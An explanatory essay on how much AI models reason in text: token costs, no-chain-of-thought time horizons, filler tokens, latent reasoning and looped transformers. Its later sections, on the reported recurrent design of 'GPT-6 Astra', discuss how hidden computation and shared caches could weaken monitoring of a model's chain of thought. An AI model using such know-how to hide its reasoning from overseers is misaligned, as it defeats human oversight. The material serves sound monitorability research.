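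The same pattern appears between large and small models of one generation. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes about model design, points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, probably because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so backtracks less. At launch prices of $6 per million output tokens for Luna and $30 for Sol, Luna's longer output still costs only 36% as much as Sol's.

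Reasoning isn't disappearing just because models need less of it to reach a given score, since users can use the saved tokens to get a higher one. Raschka notes that Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same accuracy, but not necessarily fewer across its effort settings as a whole. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra's score keeps improving as its cost per task rises from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at max.

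A small test of the next version points in both directions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, had successive models draw a pelican riding a bicycle and recorded what each drawing cost. Dividing by the price of output gives a rough token count:

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
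|---|---|---|
| High | 3,700 tokens | 2,900 tokens |
| Xhigh | 6,800 tokens | 4,400 tokens |
| Max | 12,600 tokens | 22,200 tokens |

The newer model wrote less at the two lower settings and far more at the highest. One drawing per setting is weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent with developers cutting unnecessary output from routine work while letting the model run longer at the top setting.

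A low token count can also mean that a model stopped too soon. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rating fell by about 45 points. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the models got into unproductive loops and ended tasks prematurely. OpenAI replied that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

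Total token use can grow even while each task takes fewer tokens. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that token use by its internal agents had risen about 22-fold in six months. Its researchers were giving models much more work, so using fewer tokens per task had little effect on the total.

### Where models still answer at once

Speed is the clearest reason to skip reasoning. In one standard test, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.6 Sol took about 92 seconds to produce the first word of its answer and 97 seconds to finish. Grok 4.5 started its answer after 11 seconds. A wait of a minute and a half hardly matters for an agent that works for hours, but it would be too long for a conversation or a tool that completes a line of code as someone types.

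Price matters most where there are many users or requests. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna and put deeper reasoning behind a "Think" button. Using long reasoning for every greeting and spelling question would make free chat much more expensive to run. Developers face the same problem when a program sorts millions of messages into categories, and OpenAI recommends Luna for such high-volume work.

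The Decoder doubts that letting users choose among five reasoning levels helps them, since they had largely ignored the earlier menu of models. Users who never touch the slider get the company's default. Because the company pays for the tokens, it has a reason to keep that default low for subscribers on a fixed monthly fee, even on questions where more reasoning would help.

Some open models, like GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, have no direct mode. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open models, notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason, and do so at maximum effort by default. A developer who wants fast answers from GLM-5.3 can only ask for low effort.

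With the best models, the difference between low effort and no reasoning may be too small to matter. At the lowest effort tested on Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning averaged about the length of a short sentence, and the model still answered nearly all the questions correctly.

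## Tests of what models can solve without a chain of thought

If models keep getting better at answering immediately, most questions might eventually need no chain of thought. Researchers test this by preventing a model from writing out its reasoning and seeing how hard a problem it can still solve. The usual measure is the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. It grew fairly slowly for years, then jumped with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. So far, though, models that do well without a chain of thought still do better with one.

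### How to measure a no-CoT time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced time horizons to measure how long a software task a model can complete when it is free to reason. A study called "Think Fast" (June 2026) adapted the method to immediate answers. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe how they and their co-workers did it:

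1. They kept the model from reasoning, with prompts that demanded an immediate answer and restrictions on the format of the output.
2. They estimated how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model.
3. They fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the human time rises, and read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

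With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the formula

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is three minutes and b is 1, the model gets 75% of one-minute questions right, 50% of three-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions. If b is 0.5, those figures become 63%, 50% and 37%. A flat curve like the second makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely, because a small error in the success rates moves the 50% point a long way.

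The human times are the weakest part of the method. Ward and colleagues used recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. As a check, they rated each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, used in any correct attempt out of eight. This measure doesn't depend on human times, but it leaves out questions that o3-mini never solved.

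The test may also underestimate reasoning models. They rarely have to answer without reasoning, so a better prompt might bring out more ability. But if a model remembers an answer from its training data, its horizon will look too long.

### Three minutes of human work

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose work Ward and colleagues extended, had to account for memorized answers in a mathematics test. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of the problems in well-known sets, including past AIME exams, without a chain of thought. It did no worse on the harder problems, which suggests that it was often recalling answers. So Greenblatt collected 907 mostly easy competition problems, many of them from a contest for American middle schools and from little-known Hungarian contests. On these, Opus 4.5's success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

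Greenblatt put Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME. If every estimate were double the true time, the true horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

"Think Fast" covered many more subjects. It gave more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. The horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). When measured by the number of reasoning tokens o3-mini needed, the horizon doubled every 437 days, and GPT-5.5 could immediately answer about half of the questions that took o3-mini around 1,500 tokens.

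METR had found that horizons on software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could use a chain of thought. At these rates, the horizon grows about 16-fold in two years with a chain of thought, but only about fourfold without one. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Still, Ward and colleagues note that the two trends diverged after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

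### A projection overtaken within months

Ward and colleagues also projected their trend forward, with a median no-CoT horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030. The team's follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives the later figure as 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The difference looks like rounding, since a horizon of 7 minutes at the start of 2028, doubling every 373 days, would reach about 27 minutes at the start of 2030.

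The team tested GPT-6 Astra on 7 September 2026, three months after "Think Fast" came out. They estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Even 8 minutes is more than they had projected for 2028. Their trend line reached 15 minutes in early 2029 and 40 minutes in mid-2030, so Astra was roughly two and a half to four years ahead of it.

The wide margin of error on the doubling time is not enough to explain the projection's error. Even at the interval's fastest doubling time, 167 days, GPT-5.5's three minutes would have grown to only about five by September. A curve fitted to earlier models also doesn't account for changes in design, and Astra reportedly does more computing per token than those models did.

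The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump on mathematics alone and published its results in December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such changes as a problem for oversight, since people can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve problems without writing out steps even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. In September, Astra's testers had quoted a lower AISI estimate of 30 minutes.

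AISI's times are for a strong competition student, while Greenblatt's are for a typical AIME qualifier. A problem that takes one of them six minutes may take the other ten, so the size of the jump within each study is more informative than any comparison between studies.

### Why the estimate for Astra is rough

The test was too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the collection had few long tasks that it would fail. When a model gets nearly everything right in one group of tasks and has mixed results in another, with little connection to length, the fitted curve becomes very flat. The first fit gave a horizon of two and a half hours, but that curve also implies that Astra would immediately solve a third of tasks that take a person 32 hours, which is implausible.

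The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They also repeated the calculation with different numbers of imaginary benchmarks, each time on thousands of random resamples of the data:

| Imaginary benchmarks added | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
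| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The lower end of the interval hardly changes, so there is good evidence that the horizon is at least seven or eight minutes. The upper end depends almost entirely on how many imaginary failures the team added. They added ten to balance the ten benchmarks on which Astra was nearly perfect, which is a sensible but arbitrary choice.

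A reader objected that the original curve doesn't predict zero on long tasks, so the assumption must rest on other evidence. The team replied that the original curve is uninformative too, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would very likely fail longer versions. The reply justifies adding some failures, but it doesn't show how many a fair collection of tasks would contain.

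Other ways of handling the problem give lower figures. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's results barely varied gives a horizon of about nine minutes. When the team fitted each benchmark separately, the median horizon across the 16 with usable results was two to three minutes, no longer than GPT-5.5's overall figure. But both methods discard the tasks on which Astra did best, so they probably understate its ability.

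Astra failed often enough in competition mathematics for an ordinary fit, without any of these adjustments. Its horizon there was about 15 minutes, or 24 minutes at the median of the resamples, with an interval of 17 to 41 minutes. Together with AISI's result, this makes a jump in mathematics much more certain than the overall figure.

### Which tasks improved

GPT-5.5's interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes covers the whole of Astra's estimated range, so the overall horizons can't establish that there was a jump. The scores on individual benchmarks can. Both models answered without a chain of thought:

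| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder successor) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra gained an average of 19.5 percentage points across the 37 benchmarks in the comparison, and it gained most on tasks that take several dependent steps. In the look-up task, where each entry points to the next, Astra followed chains of up to ten hops without a mistake. This is well within what the theorems on depth allow, since a network that doubles the distance covered in each round needs only about four rounds for ten hops.

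Sudoku scores hardly improved. Every entry in a sudoku restricts the others, and a solver often has to try a number, follow the consequences and go back. Astra also solved few KenKen puzzles, which work in a similar way. A written record of earlier attempts is especially useful for such puzzles, although the scores alone can't show that Astra fails because it lacks one.

The two models were tested under somewhat different conditions. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. Astra has no such setting, so the team ran it at low effort with a prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. Astra also got one attempt per question, while GPT-5.5 got eight. The new prompt may explain a few points of Astra's gain, but it could hardly explain the 54-point gain on ARC-AGI-2.

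### Meaningless tokens that help

Some models solve more problems without a chain of thought if the prompt contains irrelevant filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The network processes every position in the text, so each extra token gives it more room for intermediate results, which later positions can use in the next layer.

Greenblatt found that counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score on the mathematics problems from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, Latin placeholder text and several repetitions of the problem worked about as well. Telling the model that the numbers were meant to distract it made no difference. The benefit seems to come from the extra positions rather than from anything the filler suggests to the model.

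Astra benefits more. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, filler had these effects on its 77% score in competition mathematics:

| Numbers added | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 |

With 500 numbers, Astra got about 90% right, cutting its errors by more than half. The gain on GPQA Diamond was under four points, and on one test of strategic reasoning, ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points. The team called these quick experiments and didn't finish all of them.

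Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. This is enough when a problem splits into parts that the model can work on at the same time. It fails when each step depends on the one before, as He and colleagues found with the cup puzzle.

These experiments still weaken one simple argument for written reasoning, which is that models do better after writing a long chain of thought. Part of that improvement may come from the additional token positions rather than the words. For Opus 4.5 that part was small. Filler added 6 points on Greenblatt's problems, while 12,000 tokens of real reasoning added about 45.

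### Better pre-training

Models can develop this ability even if developers don't aim for it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 10 November 2026) found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The basic aim of pre-training is to lower perplexity.

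Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues link reinforcement learning to a greater ability of models to control what their chain of thought contains. They expect both trends to make more intelligent models harder to supervise by reading their reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence of the same strong correlation and argues that architecture can add to the effect. Astra is the obvious case, but it is a hard one to interpret. Its reported design differs from that of earlier models and its pre-training was presumably better too, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

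The correlation also doesn't identify the mechanism. A model that predicts text better may know more facts, so it has fewer to work out. It may have learned shortcuts for long calculations, or it may fit more steps into the same layers. Only the last is more reasoning in the usual sense, but all three reduce the number of questions that need a chain of thought.

### Replacing the chain of thought, or starting from a higher level

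On a fixed set of easy problems, newer models can be almost as accurate without reasoning as earlier models were with it. Opus 4.5 got 91% on Greenblatt's problems with 12,000 reasoning tokens. Nine months later, Astra got about 90% on apparently the same problems with filler and no reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 89% answering immediately, well above the 75% that a model in the o3 series reached by reasoning in January 2025.

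However, most of Greenblatt's problems need little more than basic algebra, and GPQA tests knowledge as well as reasoning. In 2025, users had to pay for a long chain of thought to get those questions answered. They no longer do, but they may now have harder questions to ask.

On harder work, models still do far better when they can reason before answering. Without a chain of thought, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics, compared with nearly five hours on METR's software tasks, where it could reason and use tools. The ratio of about 80 is only a rough guide to what reasoning adds, because the two kinds of task differ and the tools also helped.

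The Astra models also benefit from reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's general index keeps rising from low to maximum effort, and more effort makes GPT-6.2 Astra much more consistent even on easy questions.

Immediate answers are weakest on reliability. The team estimates that Astra can answer immediately and be right 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half. This estimate is more trustworthy than the 50% horizon because it depends much less on the imaginary benchmarks. Without them, it is still one minute. Anyone who needs 80% of answers to be right can therefore trust Astra's immediate answers on tasks that take a person about a minute, and should let it reason about longer ones.

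Better pre-training may make reasoning more productive. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A network that can do 15 minutes of work in one pass can also take larger steps within a chain of thought, which may be one reason newer models write fewer tokens to reach the same result.

If the horizon is now 20 minutes and goes back to doubling every 373 days, it will reach eight hours around the middle of 2031. Another jump like Astra's would bring that date forward by years. But a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems beyond some length if their steps can't run in parallel, so growth on that scale would probably require much deeper networks or ones that repeat their layers many more times.

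## Latent reasoning and looped transformers as a possible successor

A model that could take thousands of serial steps without writing anything down would have little need for a long chain of thought. One approach is to feed the network's final internal state back in as its next input, using lists of numbers instead of words. Another is to run the same layers several times before each token. Feeding the state back is the more radical change, and the best-known experiment with it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Looping has been scaled up much further, reportedly to GPT-6 Astra, but the looped models released so far still write out their reasoning.

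### Feeding the final state back in

A forward pass ends with a list of numbers called the last hidden state. Normally, the model chooses a token from it, and only that token goes back in at the first layer. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skipped the choice of token. In their method, Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. Each last hidden state, which they call a continuous thought, becomes the next input directly until another marker switches the model back to writing text.

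The model learns this from ordinary written solutions. For a problem with three written steps, training goes as follows:

1. The model learns to write all three steps and the answer.
2. The trainers replace the first step with one or two continuous thoughts, and the model learns to write the remaining steps and the answer.
3. They replace the second step and then the third, until the answer is the only text left.

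Training scores only the text that follows the continuous thoughts, so the model can use those thoughts for whatever makes the text easier to predict.

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with several alternatives on grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a web of statements like "every A is a B":

| Training method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
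|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with a fixed "pause" token for each thought | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts from the start, without stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Nearly all of Coconut's large lead over written reasoning on ProsQA, the result its supporters usually cite, came from the gradual removal of text during training. A model that went through the same training stages with nothing in place of the deleted steps did almost as well. The continuous thoughts mattered more in mathematics, where Coconut scored ten points higher than pause tokens. It still scored nine points lower than written reasoning, though it used 8 tokens per problem compared with 25 for the written chains.

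Hao and colleagues also suggest that continuous thoughts can explore several options at once, because a hidden state can carry some information about each, whereas a written token commits the model to one. In one puzzle with four possible first moves, the model at first favoured one move at 33%. One step later, it put 87% on a continuation of a different move. This looks like a search that keeps several options open, but on ProsQA the continuous thoughts scored only 1.5 points higher than removing the reasoning steps without replacing them.

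Raschka describes the "full-bandwidth transformer" of August 2026, which still reasons in words but combines the previous token with its final hidden state before each new pass. In a base model with 1 billion parameters, this design shortened the written reasoning on a mathematics benchmark without lowering accuracy, but this reduction disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.

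### Running the same layers again

Looping is an older idea. The Universal Transformer of 2018 already applied one layer repeatedly. The model that revived interest in it was Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. It produces each token in four steps:

1. Two opening layers convert the text so far into an internal representation, e.
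2. The model starts from a random state, s₀.
3. A core of four layers combines e with the current state to produce the next one, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), and repeats this r times.
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

The model therefore stores eight layers but, with r loops, runs 2 + 4r + 2 layers in total. With 32 loops, that is 132, more than most ordinary networks have. The core receives e on every loop because repeated processing could gradually lose the question if the model saw it only at the start.

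During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32 so that the model would work with different amounts of compute. Each update propagated errors back through only the last eight loops to save memory.

More loops clearly helped. The table gives accuracy on two sets of school science questions, both called ARC (they have nothing to do with the ARC-AGI puzzles), and on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects:

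| Loops | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on all three. On GSM8k, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 35% with 32 loops under strict grading, or 42% under lenient grading. The GSM8k prompts included worked examples, so the model was writing out steps as well as looping.

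The gains from extra loops levelled off sooner on easier tasks. On the harder ARC questions, Geiping and colleagues found that the model stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no examples, but after about 32 loops when it had 25 to 50 examples. Extra loops seem to help only when the model has enough material to work on.

It is harder to tell whether looping was a good use of the computing. After 180 billion tokens of training, a version that ran its core only once scored about 2% on GSM8k, while the looped version scored 9–10%. But the looped version did many times more computing on each token. Training Huginn took about as much computing as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same text. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, scored over 60% on GSM8k, though it was trained on five times as much text as Huginn.

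Looping can also cause its own training problems. Huginn's first training run stalled because each loop made the states of different tokens more alike, until the model predicted the same thing everywhere. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the state passed from one loop to the next, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third run worked after the team changed how the layers rescale their numbers and lowered the learning rate. None of these problems had shown up in small trial models.

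### From 32 loops to two

Later models have used fewer loops:

| Model | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (February 2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average |
| Ouro (October 2025) | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie (July 2026) | 6 and 20 billion | 2 |

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. They report that its two versions match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, and a small added component, the exit gate, estimates the chance of stopping after each loop. If the gate gives a 20% chance after the first loop and a 50% chance after the second, the chance of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The model stops once this combined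 chance passes a threshold the user sets. Stopping early may not save computation in practice, since Raschka found that the released software computes all four loops before choosing which one to use.

A looped model that matches an ordinary model three times its size mainly saves memory. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that looping N times during training takes about N times the computing. They argue that the fair comparison for Ouro's larger version is an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters, and for Huginn one with 112 billion. By that standard, Ouro's larger version saves no computing by matching an 8-billion-parameter model, although the comparison leaves out how much text each model was trained on.

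Their own model, Loopie, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. The larger version has 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. They began with an ordinary model of 30 billion parameters and 48 layers, then made three changes:

1. They halved the stored layers to 24 and ran each one twice. This kept the amount of computing the same but halved the memory needed for intermediate results.
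2. They used the free memory to process twice as much text at a time on each chip, which made training faster.
3. They spent the extra speed on a larger network, with 27 layers and a width of 2,304 instead of 2,048.

Computing per token is roughly proportional to layers × loops × width². Loopie therefore does

(27 × 2 × 2,304²) ÷ (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

times as many operations per token as the ordinary model, in the same training time. It overtook that model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. So Loopie makes better use of training time, partly because it makes better use of the hardware. The experiment does not show that it gets more out of each operation.

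*SMELT* (2026) tested that more directly. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice but are narrower, so they use as much compute per token as ordinary models. They also have about the same number of parameters and need similar working memory. According to Raschka, the fitted curves imply that the looped models need 6.8–18% less training compute to predict equally well. This saving is useful but far too small to make ordinary transformers obsolete.

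Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because the returns fell quickly. Using a small model with 0.25 billion active parameters, they compared running the layers N times with storing N times as many layers, and looping did best relative to the extra layers when N was two. Nanbeige's developers also found that a third loop improved the model too little to be worthwhile. However, *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) offers a recipe for training mixture-of-experts models with more loops, tested at sizes from about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

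### What a loop saves and costs

The clearest saving from looping is in storage. Nanbeige runs its 22 stored layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer network with about half the layer parameters. It still needs 44 layers of computation for every token, in training and in use.

Zhu and colleagues found that looping doesn't increase how much knowledge a model can store. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter, which suggests that a small looped model would still need to look things up. The looped models were much better at combining facts, for example when a question required following a chain of several, which fits the improvement in multi-step mathematics.

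The memory needed to run a looped transformer depends partly on its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each layer normally needs a separate entry for every loop, so four loops take four times the memory of one. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) lists constant memory use as an advantage of looping, but this requires loops to share entries. Huginn could reuse four entries per layer with no loss on a conversation benchmark, but Nanbeige did worse when its two loops shared a cache, so its developers kept the caches separate.

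Each loop also takes time, because it can't start until the one before has finished. For a network that loops all its layers, an extra loop takes about as much computing as writing an extra token. Running such a network twice per token is therefore worthwhile only if the model can then write half as many tokens, or if its answers improve enough to justify the extra computing.

So far developers have combined looped transformers with written reasoning. Gao and colleagues finished training their looped model, Loopie, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the model writes a chain of thought before it answers. Ouro, another looped model, also has a version trained to reason in text.

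### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Hashim writes that the report relied on an anonymous source familiar with Astra's development. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted the next day, The Information described the method as similar to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought readable.

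Many AI safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the new design "potentially reckless" (quoted in *Fortune*, Kahn 2026). Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

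Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He said that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said the ability to monitor models through their chains of thought was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but notes that Pachocki's figure would also fit an ordinary network with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.

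OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 3 September, says the model was trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought, as earlier reasoning models were. Kahn's article therefore wrongly suggests that a looped model's only text is its final answer. The article also says that looping can match ordinary models with 50–90% less computing, which is far more than the Loopie and SMELT experiments support. Ouro achieved savings closer to that size, but in parameters rather than computing.

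OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this change is that Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture is not the particular cause of this greater control, though it found that the control grew along with the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause of the overall decline in monitorability is unclear, and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI's statement doesn't rule that out, since it covers only Astra's control over its chain of thought.

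### What a factor of two means

Raschka considers the alarm exaggerated. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding layers does, and nobody treats a somewhat deeper model as a break with readable reasoning. If Astra writes less, he thinks the most likely reason is that it is a more capable model, just as GPT-5.6 Sol writes less than the smaller Luna. He credits most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

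This is persuasive for a fixed depth. A 32-layer network run twice has the same depth as a 64-layer network run once, and there is no obvious reason the looped one should be harder to supervise. Greenblatt worries that the depth may not be fixed. He asked whether OpenAI could raise the number of loops after training, perhaps with a little fine-tuning, and get a much more capable model. He also asked whether the design makes it natural to use far more loops in the next training run. The depth of an ordinary network can't be adjusted this way, because any extra layers have to be run throughout training.

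The published experiments give Greenblatt some support. Huginn ran at 64 loops, twice its training average, and a version with averaged parameters scored 47% on GSM8k at that setting. However, Huginn had occasionally used such high counts during training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written literature summary that reports less encouraging results from other studies. In one study at 318 million parameters, ordinary looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A stabilised version could train with up to 12, but its performance became unpredictable beyond the number it had trained with. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether frontier models behave like this, but if they do, OpenAI could not simply run Astra with more loops.

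Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection to the reassurance. He asked specialists in circuit complexity how much a depth limit restricts what a network can compute, and reports that they think the limit has to be very low to matter much. He calls a bound in the hundreds a "fake bound". The analysis interprets this as hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed that figure if individual operations are counted.

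The theorems about shuffled cups support the same conclusion. The number of shuffles a network can combine without writing out intermediate steps grows exponentially with its layers, so a network twice as deep can be much more than twice as capable. But a network can do much of that work in parallel, and extra depth helps less on tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

The analysis cites a rough estimate, from experiments on open models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought. By that estimate, a network twice as deep could handle tasks about six times as long, which is close to the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra. The match may be a coincidence, because the researchers have little confidence in the exact figure, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and GPT-5.5's depth is not public.

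Pachocki's statement also doesn't specify whether his figure for depth is for one token or a whole answer. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that if loops share cache entries, information can pass from a late loop on one token to an early loop on the next. Suppose a model runs ten loops but keeps only five entries per token. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's entry, and the next token's first loop can read what the sixth loop wrote. The chain of computation could then get longer with every token, even though no single token gets more than ten loops.

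The same post reports a test in which models had to work through long lists of small calculations and give only the final result. Astra managed lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could. On revised versions that made shortcuts harder, Astra still did about three times as well as the other models. This is evidence that Astra can do much more calculation without writing out the steps, but either better training or a shared cache could explain the improvement. One commenter argued that if Astra did share its cache, OpenAI's public statements would be close to lies.

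For the text claim, the number of loops matters less than whether hidden states can pass from token to token without limit. Running the earlier 60-layer network twice per token raises its serial depth from 5,160 to 10,320 steps, but feeding its hidden state back, as Coconut does, could raise it to millions. With two loops, a computation that takes tens of thousands of serial steps still has to go through the written text. If Astra's depth is bounded, as Pachocki says, and the bound covers whole answers, then Astra does some of its reasoning outside the text but still depends on text for the rest.

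Other developers are adding depth too. Sheffield and colleagues find it somewhat concerning that Kimi K3, a large open model, uses a different kind of attention that gives it more depth per layer than a standard transformer. But they estimate that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps in total, so even the deepest is still far closer to an ordinary transformer than to a scaled-up Coconut.

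### What keeps reasoning in text

Text has a large practical advantage in training. When a model learns from an existing document, every token is known in advance, so a single forward pass can train it on thousands of positions at once. With continuous thoughts, the model must compute each one before it can start the next. Hao and colleagues needed n + 1 sequential passes to train on n continuous thoughts, which is manageable for six thoughts but would be very slow for the thousands of steps in a modern chain of thought. Looping mostly avoids this problem because each loop can process all the positions together, which may be one reason looping has spread further than continuous thoughts.

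This advantage may shrink. In reinforcement learning, the model already has to produce its attempts one token at a time, so waiting for hidden states would add less delay. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that such designs become more practical as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute. Heavier use of reinforcement learning supports the training claim about reasoning models but could weaken the text claim, so the four claims may not all hold or fail together.

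Reasoning in text also has the advantage that human writing contains many worked solutions, explanations and corrections, which a base model learns from before reinforcement learning begins. There is no comparable collection of useful hidden states. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut on continuous thoughts from the start, without written steps, it did slightly worse on GSM8k than a model trained to answer directly. Geiping and colleagues consider it a strength of looped models that they can learn from ordinary text. Such a model learns to use its loops by predicting human writing, and it can still reason in words.

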